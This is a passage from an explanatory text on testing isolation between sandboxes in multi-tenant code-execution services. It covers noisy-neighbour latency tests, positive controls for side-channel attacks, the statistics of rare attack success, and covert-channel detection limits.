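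The assessor still has to check that the load caused the delays. When the attacking sandboxes stop, response times should return to about their earlier level. If they don't, something else may have changed, or the attack may have had a lasting effect on the host. The assessor should also repeat the sequence several times, because the 99th percentile of 1,000 requests depends on only the ten slowest. If that percentile stays between 250 and 275 ms without the load and between 780 and 1,040 ms with it in every run, the difference is probably not due to chance.

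Next, the assessor can apply one kind of load at a time. Suppose heavy disk use causes nearly all the delays, and processor and memory use have little effect. The operator adds a disk limit for each tenant and runs the test again. If the 99th percentile latency during load is now 300 ms, or 1.15 times the original, and no requests fail, the service passes.

That pass applies to the types of load tested, the number of attacking sandboxes and that model of host. It doesn't cover other attacks, such as filling the kernel's table of network connections. The assessor would need to test those separately.

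The right limits depend on the service. A benchmark that ranks programs by speed may need tighter limits than a service that draws charts, whose users may not notice an extra fifth of a second. An operator could set a stricter limit for paying customers than for a free service, as long as it tells customers what it has tested.

### Why "no leak found" doesn't mean "no leak"

An attack may fail because the service is secure, because the two sandboxes were on different hosts, or because the attack program didn't suit the processor. A good test therefore includes a positive control, which is a case where the attack should succeed. The assessor might turn off one defence on the test host and check whether the attack can then recover a made-up secret. If it can't, its failure with the defence turned on isn't evidence that the defence works.

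The positive control has to resemble the real target. One Medusa variant works only between microVMs, so an assessor who tried it directly on a server and stopped when it failed would have missed the leak.

Even a well-designed test can miss an attack that rarely succeeds. If an assessor makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because an attack with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 times. To rule out a success rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the assessor would need about 3,000 failed attempts. An attacker who can start sandboxes cheaply might make that many attempts.

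A short test can also miss a covert channel. Suppose a channel sends 1,000 binary signals per second and the receiver gets 52% of them right, compared with about 50% from guessing. In a one-second test, the receiver would get about 520 right, and pure guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the assessor might reasonably report no sign of a channel. But the channel's capacity would be about 1.15 bits per second, enough in principle to send a 256-bit key in less than four minutes.

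A longer test would find the leak. After 100 seconds, the receiver would have about 52,000 of 100,000 signals right, which would almost never happen by guessing. A report should therefore give the smallest leak the test could have detected, since "we found no channel above one bit per second on this processor" is much more useful than "we found no channel".

Andronchik and Lokhmakov similarly keep inconclusive results separate from passes. For example, they checked whether each sandbox had the same privileges as the host. In arrakis and microsandbox it did, but only because the sandboxed program and the test program on the host were both running as administrators. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded this as inconclusive because the match couldn't show whether anything had leaked.

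Finally, a negative result can become outdated even if the service doesn't change. A careful assessor who tested the cache attack on Google Cloud Run before Zhao and colleagues developed their faster methods could have found it impractical.
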